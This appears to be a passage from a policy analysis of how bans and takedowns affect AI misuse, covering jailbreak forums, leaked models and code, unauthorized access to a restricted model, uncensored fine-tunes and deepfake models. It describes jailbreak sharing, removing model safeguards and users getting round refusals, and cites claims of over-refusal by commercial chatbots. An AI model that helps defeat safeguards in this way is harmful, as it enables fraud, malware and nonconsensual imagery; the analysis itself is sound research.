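People who post hateful jokes usually want others to see and applaud them. A ban that breaks up the audience removes much of that reward, which may be why so little of the behaviour reappeared elsewhere on Reddit. But a jailbreak works without an audience, so someone who has saved the prompt can still paste it into a chatbot after the forum is banned, or send it to a friend. A jailbreak forum could therefore lose most of its members and posts while the use of jailbreaks fell much less.

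Two of the forums Thomas and colleagues studied are closer to a jailbreak forum because people used them for practical purposes. In March 2018 Reddit banned r/GunsForSale, where people arranged gun sales, and r/DarkNetMarkets, where they discussed illicit online markets. The researchers compared active users' posts and comments across Reddit in the year before the ban with those in the year after. One comparison group came from similar forums and the other from r/AskReddit, a large general forum.

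The r/GunsForSale ban had practically no effect on how much its users posted, and no significant number left Reddit. Other gun forums stayed open, and a new one for selling accessories appeared on the day of the ban. Users of r/DarkNetMarkets made about four to six fewer posts and comments a week than expected, depending on the comparison group. The ban may not have caused all of that decline, because the price of Bitcoin had crashed three months earlier and the users' activity had already dropped.

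The difference between these two forums fits Becker's account, in which people switch when a good substitute is readily available. Jailbreakers had Discord, so their case looks more like the gun owners'. But the researchers counted only activity on Reddit, so they couldn't tell whether the users of r/DarkNetMarkets had stopped buying drugs, stopped talking about it or moved to another forum.

Jailbreakers also depend on one another, even if they have saved prompts, because developers patch jailbreaks. Someone who saved ten good prompts before the Reddit ban would probably find that many of them failed on later models. They would then need new prompts and other people to report which ones still work. The ban may therefore have affected casual users only after a delay, when their old prompts stopped working and they had no familiar place to look for replacements.

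How much the loss of readers matters depends on how long each jailbreak lasts. A rough measure of use is

use = new jailbreaks × people each one reaches × days each one works

Suppose a ban cuts the number of people reached to an eighth, as happened to the number of people posting when the incels moved. Total use would stay the same only if each jailbreak lasted eight times as long, for example 16 weeks instead of two. That is possible for prompts that people keep private to avoid detection, but it seems unlikely for most prompts on a Discord server that anybody can join. The number of new jailbreaks could also rise or fall. By this reasoning, the ban probably reduced total use, though by less than the loss of members suggests.

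Inie and colleagues found in interviews that some of the people who invent jailbreaks want an audience. For them, losing Reddit resembles what happened to the hate forums, and they might publish less. They could also look for attention on X, where a large following doesn't depend on any one forum.

The risk of escalation comes mainly from whom the displaced members meet next. On Reddit, a curious beginner could read about jailbreaks without encountering criminals. Someone who follows links from X to Discord and then to Telegram may end up among people selling jailbreaks for fraud or hacking. This would resemble the gateway effect that Hobbs and Roberts found in China. Such an effect is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that former members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak took that route.

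*When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (2021) identifies unusual words that are much more common in one forum than elsewhere and tracks their use before and after a ban. Researchers could apply the same method to jailbreakers, who have plenty of jargon and named prompts. With an archive of r/ChatGPTJailbreak's posts, they could check whether its vocabulary appeared in other public forums after December 2025, and whether people with the same usernames brought it there. This would miss private Discord servers and Telegram groups, where displaced jailbreakers who fear another ban have most reason to go.

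## Leaked models and code: cases with and without takedowns

Banning a forum scatters its audience, but a leaked file works just as well for someone who downloads it alone. Owners of leaked AI models and code have therefore mostly targeted the copies rather than the people sharing them. Their responses since 2022 have ranged from joking about attribution to having thousands of copies removed.

| Case | What got out | What the owner did | What people did next |
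|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Image models and source code | Confirmed a break-in | Merged the weights into new image models |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Weights | Tried to remove copies, then released a successor openly | Built chatbots, some of which later moved to models with freer licences |
| miqu, January 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | Acknowledged the leak and left the upload alone | Made merged and altered versions |
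| Claude Code, March 2026 | Source code of a programming tool | Had about 8,100 GitHub projects disabled, then backed down on most | Rewrote the tool in other programming languages |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Access to a model, but no files | Investigated | Used it quietly for small tasks |

### LLaMA, from leak to open release

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. It offered the weights only to researchers, officials and members of civil society who applied through a form and were approved. Soon afterwards a user of 4chan's technology board posted a torrent of the smallest and largest models, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023). Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so no single website has to host it. Somebody then proposed adding the torrent link beside the application form on Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub,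 a code-sharing site, and described it as a way to save bandwidth. A second proposal linked to another set of weights.

The joke mocked the application process. If it had appeared a few weeks later, it would have looked like a reaction to Meta's takedowns.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that Meta at first fought to remove the weights. It could send takedown notices to websites that hosted the files, but not to everyone sharing them by torrent. Meta's legal position was also uncertain, because copyright normally requires a human author and a training program sets the numbers in a weights file. Anyone who contested a notice on that ground would have had to give Meta their name and address.

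Meta's licence still influenced people who had a business to protect. GPT4All, from the company Nomic, was one of the best-known early projects built on LLaMA. Its GitHub page gained over 20,000 stars (users' bookmarks) in a week, and Nomic's Discord server grew to more than 10,000 people. Many of them wanted a model they could use commercially, which LLaMA's research-only licence ruled out. *GPT4All* (2023) describes how Nomic therefore repeated the training on GPT-J, an older model whose licence allowed commercial use. The new version did no better than other prominent open models in Nomic's tests. Nomic switched to a lawful substitute even though LLaMA's weights were free to download, which suggests that legal risk can deter an identifiable company even when it has no effect on an anonymous uploader.

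On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 and let anybody download the weights. Developers made many variants, and Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek later released open-weight models of their own. The order of events doesn't show whether the LLaMA leak led Meta to release Llama 2 openly, because Meta had been giving LLaMA to researchers from the start and had commercial reasons to want developers using its models regardless of the leak. The new release also makes the takedowns harder to judge. Few people had any reason to look for the leaked version after July 2023, so a drop in downloads of the old weights could be mistaken for successful enforcement.

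### NovelAI and miqu

NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-written stories, added an anime-style image generator in October 2022. Within days, an intruder had copied the company's source code and image models, and a torrent of them was circulating. NovelAI confirmed the break-in. The leak let people produce at home what NovelAI's customers paid for, and hobbyists merged the leaked weights with those of other image models. Many users believed that Anything V3, a popular free anime model, was derived from the leaked one.

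The French company Mistral reacted much more calmly to its own leak. In late January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a language model called miqu to Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's private models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old model. He also suggested in a comment on the upload page that the uploader might consider attribution. The file stayed online, and hobbyists made merged and enlarged versions of it.

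One might expect a contested leak to spread further than a tolerated one if takedowns backfire, and less far if they work. Torrents leave no complete record of downloads, so nobody can compare LLaMA and miqu by number of copies. Judged by what people built with them, LLaMA spread much further than the tolerated miqu, even though Meta contested the leak.

Differences between the models probably explain this better than the owners' responses do. LLaMA's smallest version had 7 billion parameters and could run on a good home computer, while miqu had 70 billion and needed expensive hardware. LLaMA also had few alternatives when it arrived. By January 2024, people could lawfully download Llama 2, the model Mistral had built miqu from.

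Owners also choose which leaks to tolerate. Mistral had little to lose by joking about the leak of an old model, and it said that better ones were coming. A company whose best model had just leaked, or whose subscribers paid for the leaked product, would have more reason to fight. A comparison of tolerated and contested leaks therefore partly reflects how much each leak harmed its owner.

### The Claude Code leak

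On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published a routine update to Claude Code that accidentally included a debugging file. The file pointed to an archive of the tool's source code, which contained nearly 2,000 files and about 512,000 lines. The security researcher Chaofan Shou announced the discovery in an X post that had drawn more than 28.8 million views when The Hacker News (2026) reported on it. Within hours people had copied the code to GitHub and begun analyzing it, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*. Anthropic blamed human error and withdrew the faulty version.

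The leaked code was the software that selects what information to send to Anthropic's models and lets them work through tasks in steps. Nobody obtained the weights of the models themselves. Georgia Jenkins, writing on the copyright blog IPKat, thinks this software is perhaps what makes Claude Code so valuable (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*). The code also revealed dozens of features that Anthropic had built but not released. A takedown can remove the files from a website, but competitors could learn about Anthropic's plans by reading the files once.

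### From 8,100 repositories to 97

On GitHub, a fork is a user's own copy of a repository (a project) and stays linked to the original. Under a policy announced in GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), GitHub leaves forks up when it removes the original, unless the takedown notice explicitly includes them.

Anthropic's notice included the forks. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Anthropic claimed most of them infringed its copyright to the same extent as the original repository. Because the network contained more than 100 repositories, GitHub disabled all of them, over 8,100 in total.

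Many of those repositories contained nothing from the leak. Some were forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which developers are free to fork. Daniel San's fork held only skills (instructions for the tool), examples and documentation, and another developer, Theo, had only edited a skill in his. The leaked copy probably belonged to the same network of forks as the public repository, which would explain how one notice reached so many people. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said the company had not intended this and was working with GitHub to fix it. According to Jenkins, Anthropic narrowed its request within hours to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub could restore the others.

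The final request covered 97 repositories, only 1.2% of those GitHub had disabled. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026), had described the original removals as "more than 8,000 copies and adaptations" of the code. If only those 97 were real copies, that figure overstates the amount of leaked material removed by a factor of about 80.

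Some accounts also confuse repositories with notices. Jenkins's headline refers to 8,100 notices, and heise online's *Claude Code Leak* repeats the figure. GitHub received only 2,661 such notices in all of 2025, affecting 47,288 repositories. Receiving 8,100 in a day or two would have been extraordinary, but one broad notice can easily disable thousands of repositories.

Disabling innocent people's work weakens deterrence as well as annoying them. A penalty gives people a reason to avoid an offence only if offenders are more likely to suffer it than everybody else:

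deterrent = (chance of a penalty for offenders − chance for non-offenders) × size of the penalty

If GitHub disables harmless forks as readily as leaked copies, a developer gains no protection by staying away from the leak. Narrowing the takedown request restored that protection. But the penalty for sharing the leak was still small, since most people lost a public copy of code they could keep on their own computers.

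The original notice also met Sherman's condition that people see a punishment as undeserved. The technology writer Gergely Orosz called it DMCA abuse and said filing a notice against something that doesn't infringe copyright was "neither OK, nor legal". Such anger could lead to defiance, but the developers who lost harmless forks mostly complained in public, and there is no sign that they began sharing leaked code in response.

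### Claw-code

The most popular successor to the leaked code was a rewrite called claw-code. In *Rewriting Project Claw Code*, the project's introduction on GitHub, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin recalls waking at 4 a.m. on 31 March to a flood of messages about the leak. Jin's girlfriend worried that just having the code on a computer could lead to legal action. Jin describes responding to this pressure by rewriting the core features in another programming language, Python, and putting the result online before sunrise. OpenAI's programming tool Codex did much of the work. A version in a third language, Rust, soon followed.

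Jin said the rewrite came before GitHub's mass removals. The Wall Street Journal reported that it came after Anthropic's request and that the programmer wanted to keep the information available without risking a takedown. Both accounts could be true if the newspaper was describing a later version. The expectation of enforcement mattered whether or not a notice had already arrived.

Jin's behaviour looks more like deterrence and displacement than defiance. The repository originally stored the leaked code, but Jin removed it after considering the legal and ethical questions. The threat of legal action seems to have stopped Jin from publishing Anthropic's files, which was what Anthropic could forbid. It also pushed Jin towards a substitute that was harder to remove and probably more useful to other developers, because they could adapt it.

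The substitute was initially much less capable than the original. Jin acknowledged that the Python version was not yet a full replacement, though the project described the Rust version as a complete working program. Both versions still needed an AI model to work, so claw-code did not give anyone access to a model they could not already use.

Many people starred (bookmarked) or forked (copied) the project. Jin claimed it had 50,000 stars within two hours of publication. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites a report that one rewrite reached 100,000 stars in a day. There's AI For That's *Rewriting Project Claw Code* page later listed 161,396 stars and 101,024 forks, and OSS Insight, which analyses GitHub activity, lists 108,748 forks.

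Claw-code's reputation as the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history is less certain. Cochran (2026) gives that distinction to a different project, OpenClaw, in a post on GitHub's own blog, *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Both claims could be true if one refers to growth in the first hours and the other to growth over a longer period. A star takes one click, so 161,396 stars don't mean that close to that many people used the program.

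The early numbers may also reflect demand for the leak itself. The Hacker News reported that the leaked code remained available in a repository with more than 84,000 stars and 82,000 forks. Those totals are so large that the repository may have been claw-code, either before Jin removed the leaked files or afterward, if The Hacker News didn't notice they were gone. If so, stars nearly doubled between that count and the later one, while forks rose by only about 23%. Many people apparently rushed to copy the repository at the start, as one would expect if they thought it would soon disappear. Copies of the video downloader youtube-dl multiplied similarly after GitHub removed it in 2020.

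### Why the rewrite survived

*Vibe Coding* reports that the AI-written versions persisted on decentralized platforms outside US jurisdiction. That may be true of some, but claw-code was still on GitHub, an American site, when Jenkins wrote a month after the leak, so it had survived without leaving US jurisdiction.

Anthropic may have had legal reasons to leave it alone. The traditional way to copy a program's functions lawfully is a "clean room", in which one team studies the original and describes it, and a second team that has never seen the original writes new code from that description. Jin calls the Python version a clean-room rewrite but also describes a session that began with reading the original's structure. No court has decided whether code counts as an independent creation when someone gives the original to an AI system and asks for a new version. Jenkins suspects that claw-code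 is a derivative work, which would normally need Anthropic's permission.

Anthropic's own copyright claim also has a weakness, because US law protects only works with enough human authorship. Cherny has said that Claude Code wrote 100% of his recent code, and Jenkins cites a figure of about 90% for the tool as a whole. If Anthropic sued over claw-code, the defendant could argue that Anthropic held no copyright in much of the original. Anthropic may have preferred not to test that argument in court, so the rewrite's survival doesn't show that a takedown would have failed.

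According to Jenkins, a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI, also helped Jin by giving him free credit for its Grok model, which Jin said had "greatly helped with the rewrite". Leaks of commercial software can attract rivals who gain from the owner's loss, as well as hobbyists who enjoy the challenge.

### The leak, the publicity and the notice

An earlier leak of Claude Code offers a rough comparison. In February 2025, an early version exposed its source code in a similar way, and Anthropic removed it (Fortune, 2026). The following month, Anthropic (2025) sent GitHub a takedown notice over Claude Code, after GitHub had asked for changes to an earlier draft. Neither the leak nor the notice led to anything on the scale of claw-code.

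The 2026 notice was much broader, but other things had also changed. Claude Code was a new research preview in early 2025, and a year later it was one of the most closely watched programming tools in the world. AI systems had also become good enough to rewrite much of a large program overnight. Either change could explain the different outcome, even if the notice provoked no backlash.

The sequence of events also suggests that the code spread mainly because of the leak and the publicity about it. Shou's post drew attention to the leaked file, and people had copied the code across GitHub before Anthropic could act. According to Jin, the first rewrite was finished that same night. The mass removal brought more coverage and gave people a grievance, but it came after much of the copying.

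The break-even formula depends on the share of copies the takedown removed, and estimates of that share differ widely. If the repository described by The Hacker News and all of its 82,000 forks held the leaked code, removing 97 copies reduced the total by about 0.1%, and a tiny amount of extra copying would have made the takedown backfire. But if that repository was claw-code and most of its forks held only the rewrite, the 97 could have been most of the direct copies on GitHub. If they were 80% of those copies, copying from the rest would have had to increase more than fivefold to cancel out the removal.

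PiunikaWeb's report that the leaked files had become harder to find fits the second possibility better, but PiunikaWeb published it the day after the leak, while many innocent repositories were also missing. The real copies are also hard to count because criminals made fake ones. Trend Micro, a security company, found that within 24 hours criminals were using GitHub repositories labelled as leaked Claude Code to spread malware, including a password stealer. A count of repositories by name would include some of these fakes.

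Applying the formula to the roughly 8,000 other repositories gives a much clearer result. Disabling projects that held no leaked code removed no copies, so any extra copying caused by the publicity could only hurt Anthropic. The original notice could hardly have reduced circulation more than a narrower one would have, and it carried a greater risk of prompting more copying.

Researchers could probably find out how much damage the publicity did. OSS Insight draws its figures from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity that shows when people starred or forked a project. If forks of the leaked code or the rewrite were slowing and then sped up when GitHub disabled the 8,100 repositories, the notice would be a likely cause. A steady decline through the same hours would point to the leak itself. The timing would need to be precise, since the episode lasted only a few days and news of the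 rewrite appeared alongside news of the takedown.

Anthropic may have had aims besides reducing the number of copies. One Slashdot commenter thought the notices would make the damage worse, but another pointed out that they could help in a later lawsuit against a company that used the code. Otherwise, the defendant could ask why Anthropic had never tried to remove it. On this view, the notices could deter competitors from putting the leaked code into their products even if individual programmers kept copies. GitHub's star counts would not measure that effect.

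### The private group that reached Mythos

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that about 40 companies would get access to strengthen their defences. A handful of people in a private Discord channel gained access the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One member worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group never had the weights, so it depended on Anthropic's servers and could lose access at any time.

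The group reportedly used Mythos regularly for about two weeks without carrying out cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes harmless tasks such as building simple test websites, and cites a source who said the group also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Publicly available models can build simple websites too, so the members may mainly have wanted to try models that other people couldn't use.

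Keeping to dull tasks would also have helped the group avoid detection. Anthropic can monitor requests that pass through its systems, and an attempt to break into a bank would stand out more than another test website. In Becker's terms, the chance of a penalty depends on what people do with the model as well as on whether they have permission to use it. The group's restraint could therefore reflect either fear of detection or a lack of interest in attacking anyone.

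The way the story came out offers somewhat better evidence of fear. Bloomberg's source asked for anonymity "for fear of reprisal", though it isn't clear whether this person belonged to the group. The source still gave documents to a journalist, so fear seems to have affected their willingness to be named more than their willingness to talk.

If the members held back to avoid getting caught, deterrence made their use of the model less serious but didn't stop the unauthorized access. Secrecy would also have limited access to far fewer people than the thousands who copied Claude Code. This kind of deterrence works only while the model stays on the developer's servers.

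David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). He also inferred that China must already have breached Mythos if "some random Discord online forum" could. The first argument is persuasive, but the second is weak because the group included a contractor, an advantage that a foreign intelligence service would not automatically have.

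Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the group had got beyond the contractor's systems. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April. That was too early to tell whether Anthropic would identify the members, let alone whether punishing them would discourage others.

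## Uncensored models and removal by hosting sites

Anthropic could demand the removal of Claude Code's source because it claimed to own the code. The developer of an open-weight model can rarely make such a claim against an uncensored fine-tune, because the licence usually lets people alter the weights and share the result. Hosting sites therefore mostly decide whether these models stay online. So far they have acted mainly against image models that depict real people, and much less against uncensored language models.

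### Why people make them

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious.

Eric Hartford, who made some of the first popular uncensored language models, explained his reasons in an essay in May 2023. He thought built-in refusals imposed one culture's values on everybody and obstructed legitimate work, such as writing novels with violent or sexual scenes. He also argued that people should control the software on their own computers, and that anyone who wants to add their own rules needs to start with a model that doesn't have somebody else's rules. Security workers have another reason to use uncensored models, because commercial models sometimes refuse ordinary defensive tasks.

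The programs people build with the models only partly match these reasons. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored language models. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16% each. An AI model classified a quarter of the programs as openly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or malware. The rest could serve either honest or harmful purposes.

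### How many there are

Uploads of uncensored language models to Hugging Face, including compressed copies, rose to a peak of between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026, according to 10a Labs. The number of uncensored image models has also grown quickly. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the models on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, that produce deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people). *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight sites for image models openly advertised for a use that at least one major site restricts.

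| Study | What it counted | Models |
|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Uncensored language models on Hugging Face, including compressed copies | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | Original uncensored language models on Hugging Face, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Civitai models tagged "Celebrity", to December 2024 | 34,439 |
| Wang and colleagues | Image models advertised for restricted uses, to May 2026 | 23,947 |

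Some of these definitions are very broad. The most downloaded model in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, with over 19 million downloads, was released by Mistral without safeguards, so nobody had to uncensor it. About 38% of the models Wang and colleagues counted infringe intellectual property, for instance by drawing famous cartoon characters. About 76% are for sexual or nude images, and some fall into both groups.

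People had downloaded the celebrity models on Civitai 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 times per model. Hawkins and colleagues examined about 2,000 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face in more detail and found that 96% depicted women.

A few accounts produce a large share of the models. On Civitai, 2,804 people had uploaded a celebrity model. Half of them uploaded only one, while a single user uploaded 975. Among makers of uncensored language models, 61% published only one, and 22 accounts made 31% of the originals. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies.

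Hugging Face could therefore remove half of those copies by closing three accounts. But one of the three had converted more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary, so closing it would affect many people with no interest in uncensored models. Another of the three, which had supplied 11% of all the compressed copies, disappeared after 10a Labs collected its data. Its disappearance could have shown whether removing an account reduces downloads of the models it had copied, but 10a Labs did not measure this.

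### GPT-4chan and Eric Hartford

In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, an open-weight model he had trained further on posts from 4chan's politics board. He had already used bots running the model to post thousands of messages there. Many AI researchers condemned the experiment. Hugging Face restricted the model and then blocked downloads, but people who already had the file continued to share it elsewhere.

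The block made GPT-4chan harder to get but didn't eliminate it. No good count of later downloads exists, so it is unclear whether the controversy attracted more people than the block deterred. Better open-weight models also appeared within a year, so most people had little reason to look for an old one that imitated 4chan.

After Hartford published an uncensored version of the WizardLM model in 2023, a critic on Hugging Face objected and reportedly threatened to complain to Microsoft, where Hartford worked. Hugging Face left the model up, and Hartford later created the Dolphin family of uncensored models. By 2026 he had published 1,566 repositories on Hugging Face, and Dolphin models powered 30% of the programs that 10a Labs found.

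Hartford's case is a poor example of defiance because he had started publishing uncensored models before the complaint and never received the threatened penalty. Many users also supported him publicly, so the dispute may have raised his status more than it harmed him.

### Civitai and the payment firms

Civitai's first ban on requests to depict real people, in August 2024, did not stop them. Users of the site post requests, called bounties, that offer a small payment to anyone who fulfills them. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and found 323 that sought deepfakes, 24 of them explicit. Civitai displays a notice on requests for real people that allows only non-sexual images, but it was missing from ten of the 24 explicit requests.

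Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the same month as the ban, and reached almost 2,400 in December. The release of Flux is a much better explanation for the jump than defiance of the ban, which covered only paid requests. Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight image model that people could adapt cheaply, that same August. By December, 44% of the new Flux add-ons that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Civitai depicted real people.

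Civitai went further in 2025, tightening its content rules on 23 April and banning all models of real people in May. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws. Civitai's card payments stopped that month anyway, and it turned to cryptocurrency.

The payment firms had leverage over Civitai rather than over the people making the models. By the end of 2024, all the celebrity models together had earned about $1,500 in tips on the site, so losing that income could hardly have deterred their makers. But Civitai needed revenue to serve 12 to 13 million visitors a month. Some makers earn money elsewhere. Wang and colleagues linked 668 models, mostly of pornography and copyrighted characters, to one operation that had completed 914 paid commissions.

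### Archived and uploaded again

After Civitai announced its ban on models of real people, users organised to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had uploaded over 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. They had time to do this because Civitai announced the ban before removing all the models.

Five thousand is about 15% of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted five months before the ban. The true share on Hugging Face was probably lower, because makers kept adding models to Civitai between the count and the ban. But people also saved models elsewhere, and *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that copies can remain on users' computers or pass through private channels. Volunteers may also have saved the most popular models first, in which case the surviving copies would account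 for much more than 15% of past downloads.

A site called CivArchive began preserving Civitai's models before the May ban. Wang and colleagues found a large spike in its listings on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. They call this a migration and suggest that the rules influenced where makers published. But CivArchive copies its listings from other sites, so a spike on a single day looks more like bulk archiving than thousands of makers deciding to move.

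By May 2026, CivArchive listed 8,318 of the models in the study, and Civitai had removed 997 of them, or 12%. This figure is easy to misread. It gives the share of archived models that Civitai had removed, whereas judging the removals requires the share of removed models that survived:

survival rate = removed models still available elsewhere ÷ all removed models

The study counts 997 such models that survived on CivArchive but doesn't report how many Civitai removed, so the survival rate there is unknown. It would be about 83% if Civitai had removed 1,200 such models, but only about 10% if it had removed 10,000.

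Counting files can also exaggerate how much people saved. CivArchive relies heavily on Hugging Face for storage, and two of the Hugging Face repositories it used held the same 9,982 files. The second copy makes the archive harder to destroy but adds no models.

### Harder to find

A model can survive removal and still lose most of its users. Before the ban, anyone could browse celebrity models by tag on Civitai. The archived files are much harder to come across. Of 942 Hugging Face repositories that stored files for CivArchive, 62% had no description and another 18% had a blank one. A search there for a celebrity's name could therefore miss the files, although CivArchive's listings lead to them.

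The missing descriptions also hide the files from moderators. Hugging Face acts mostly on users' reports, and does so unevenly. When Transformer sent the company links to specific models for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company removed some but not all of them. A follow-up, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, found that most of the users Transformer had identified still appeared to have accounts. In Becker's terms, the penalty for uploading a forbidden model was close to zero, since uploaders lost only the hosted copy and could keep the file at home. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a later study by the nonprofit AI Forensics, which found that the site still hosted tools for making deepfake porn.

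Evidence from language models suggests that convenience matters a great deal. Ollama lets people install a model with a single command. It appeared in the instructions for 43% of the programs that 10a Labs found, while the instructions for only 14% involved downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. Developers created about 30 such programs a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began as Ollama matured, months before the surge in new uncensored models.

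If Ollama stopped offering uncensored models, many casual users might not bother to find them elsewhere, just as most people in China never installed a VPN. This is only an inference from the growth in programs when models became easier to install, and removing models could have a smaller effect. People who already knew what they wanted would probably look for it.

### New models

The 2025 rules do not seem to have discouraged makers much. Wang and colleagues found 451 new models of the kinds they studied on Civitai in April 2025 and 446 in May. This comparison is limited, though, because they counted any type of model restricted by at least one of seven sites, and Civitai allowed the most common type, sexualised poses. Most makers therefore had little reason to stop. The ban on depicting real people also came too late in May to have much effect on that month's total.

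There is also no sign of a burst of new models released in protest. Production has instead increased as better models and tools became available. Heretic, the program that set off the surge in uncensored language models in November 2025, was used to make more than half of that month's original uncensored models. The number of makers grew from about 640 to at least 1,055 over the next few months. The share of uncensored versions based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% by the second quarter of 2025, mainly because Alibaba's Qwen models had become widely used.

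Checking models before they are published may prevent more harm than deleting them later. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to produce photorealistic images of minors. But screening on one site has limited reach. Across eight sites, Wang and colleagues classified 1,105 models as sexualising minors, a category not limited to photorealistic images.

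To separate the effects of removals from those of new releases, researchers would need to compare makers who lost models with similar makers who did not, and follow both groups through the same releases. The existing studies mostly count models, so if a maker quit after a removal and a newcomer took their place, the count could stay the same.

### The end of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes, a website where people shared sexual deepfakes and learned to make them, was the product of an earlier ban. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) reports that it opened in February 2018, eight days after Reddit removed the forum r/deepfakes. By November 2023 it hosted 43,000 videos with more than 1.5 billion views, according to research quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025).

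The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later, MrDeepfakes closed permanently, saying a critical service provider had withdrawn.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened on 4chan and two sites they don't name. For each site, they estimated what would have happened otherwise by combining its other pornographic sections into a mix that had closely tracked the deepfake section before the law passed. They then measured how far the deepfake section departed from that mix over the next 23 weeks.

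| Section | Average weekly change in posts | Larger than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | +737 | Yes |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | Yes |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | No |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | No |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Probably, but the test had few comparisons |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86% were requests for deepfakes or similar fake images. Many of the targets were private individuals, such as classmates and coworkers.

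These results are strong evidence that the law and the closure did not deter people on the three sites in the short term. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity mostly moved, but the increase looks too large for that. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. The increase on Site A alone was more than five times that. Even if posting on MrDeepfakes was well above its average by 2025 and every contributor moved to Site A, they would probably have had to post much more than before to produce that increase.

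The increase could be a backfire if publicity about the law or the closure attracted newcomers. But posts on Site A began pulling ahead in mid-March, weeks before either event. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the US law or reacted to new British rules that took effect that month. Better AI tools are another plausible cause. They would increase posts in a deepfake section but not in the ordinary pornographic sections used for comparison, so the resulting growth would be counted as an effect of the law and the closure. Some of the increase was probably displacement, but it is unclear how much.

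The study also counted posts rather than viewers. MrDeepfakes had an enormous audience, and some of those people may have watched fewer deepfakes once the best-known site was gone, even if its contributors moved elsewhere.

In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure of 12 websites that sold sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people. *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports that nobody had been charged and that Bragg acknowledged many similar sites were still running. Bragg wanted to focus on the companies that host them, which makes sense given that MrDeepfakes closed after losing a service provider.

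### Do strict chatbots create the demand?

Some makers of uncensored models argue that commercial AI companies create the demand for them by refusing too much. Grosse and Ebert's survey gives this some support, since most of the chatbot users who remembered a refusal had tried to get around it. Some people will also pay for fewer refusals. The company Venice.ai commissioned a version of Dolphin from Hartford and sells access to it alongside mainstream models.

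People also use commercial models for forbidden purposes when those models allow it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of deepfake technology, describes Telegram groups whose members made sexual deepfakes with Grok, xAI's commercial model. If a permissive commercial model attracts such users, stricter commercial models probably push some of them towards open-weight models.

But strictness doesn't explain the timing of the growth very well. Davies found that the safeguards on leading commercial models had improved most for dangerous biology, which few ordinary users ask about. The largest increases in deepfake and uncensored models came with Flux and Heretic, and programs that use uncensored models multiplied as Ollama made them easy to install. People also run models at home for reasons unrelated to refusals, such as privacy and avoiding subscription fees.

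The argument is most convincing for uses that companies could reasonably allow, such as sexual fiction for adults or routine security work. If commercial models handled these well, fewer people would need an uncensored model, and fewer would end up with one that also helps with fraud. Looser rules would do little to reduce demand from people who want malware or sexual images of a classmate, because companies would presumably still refuse those requests.

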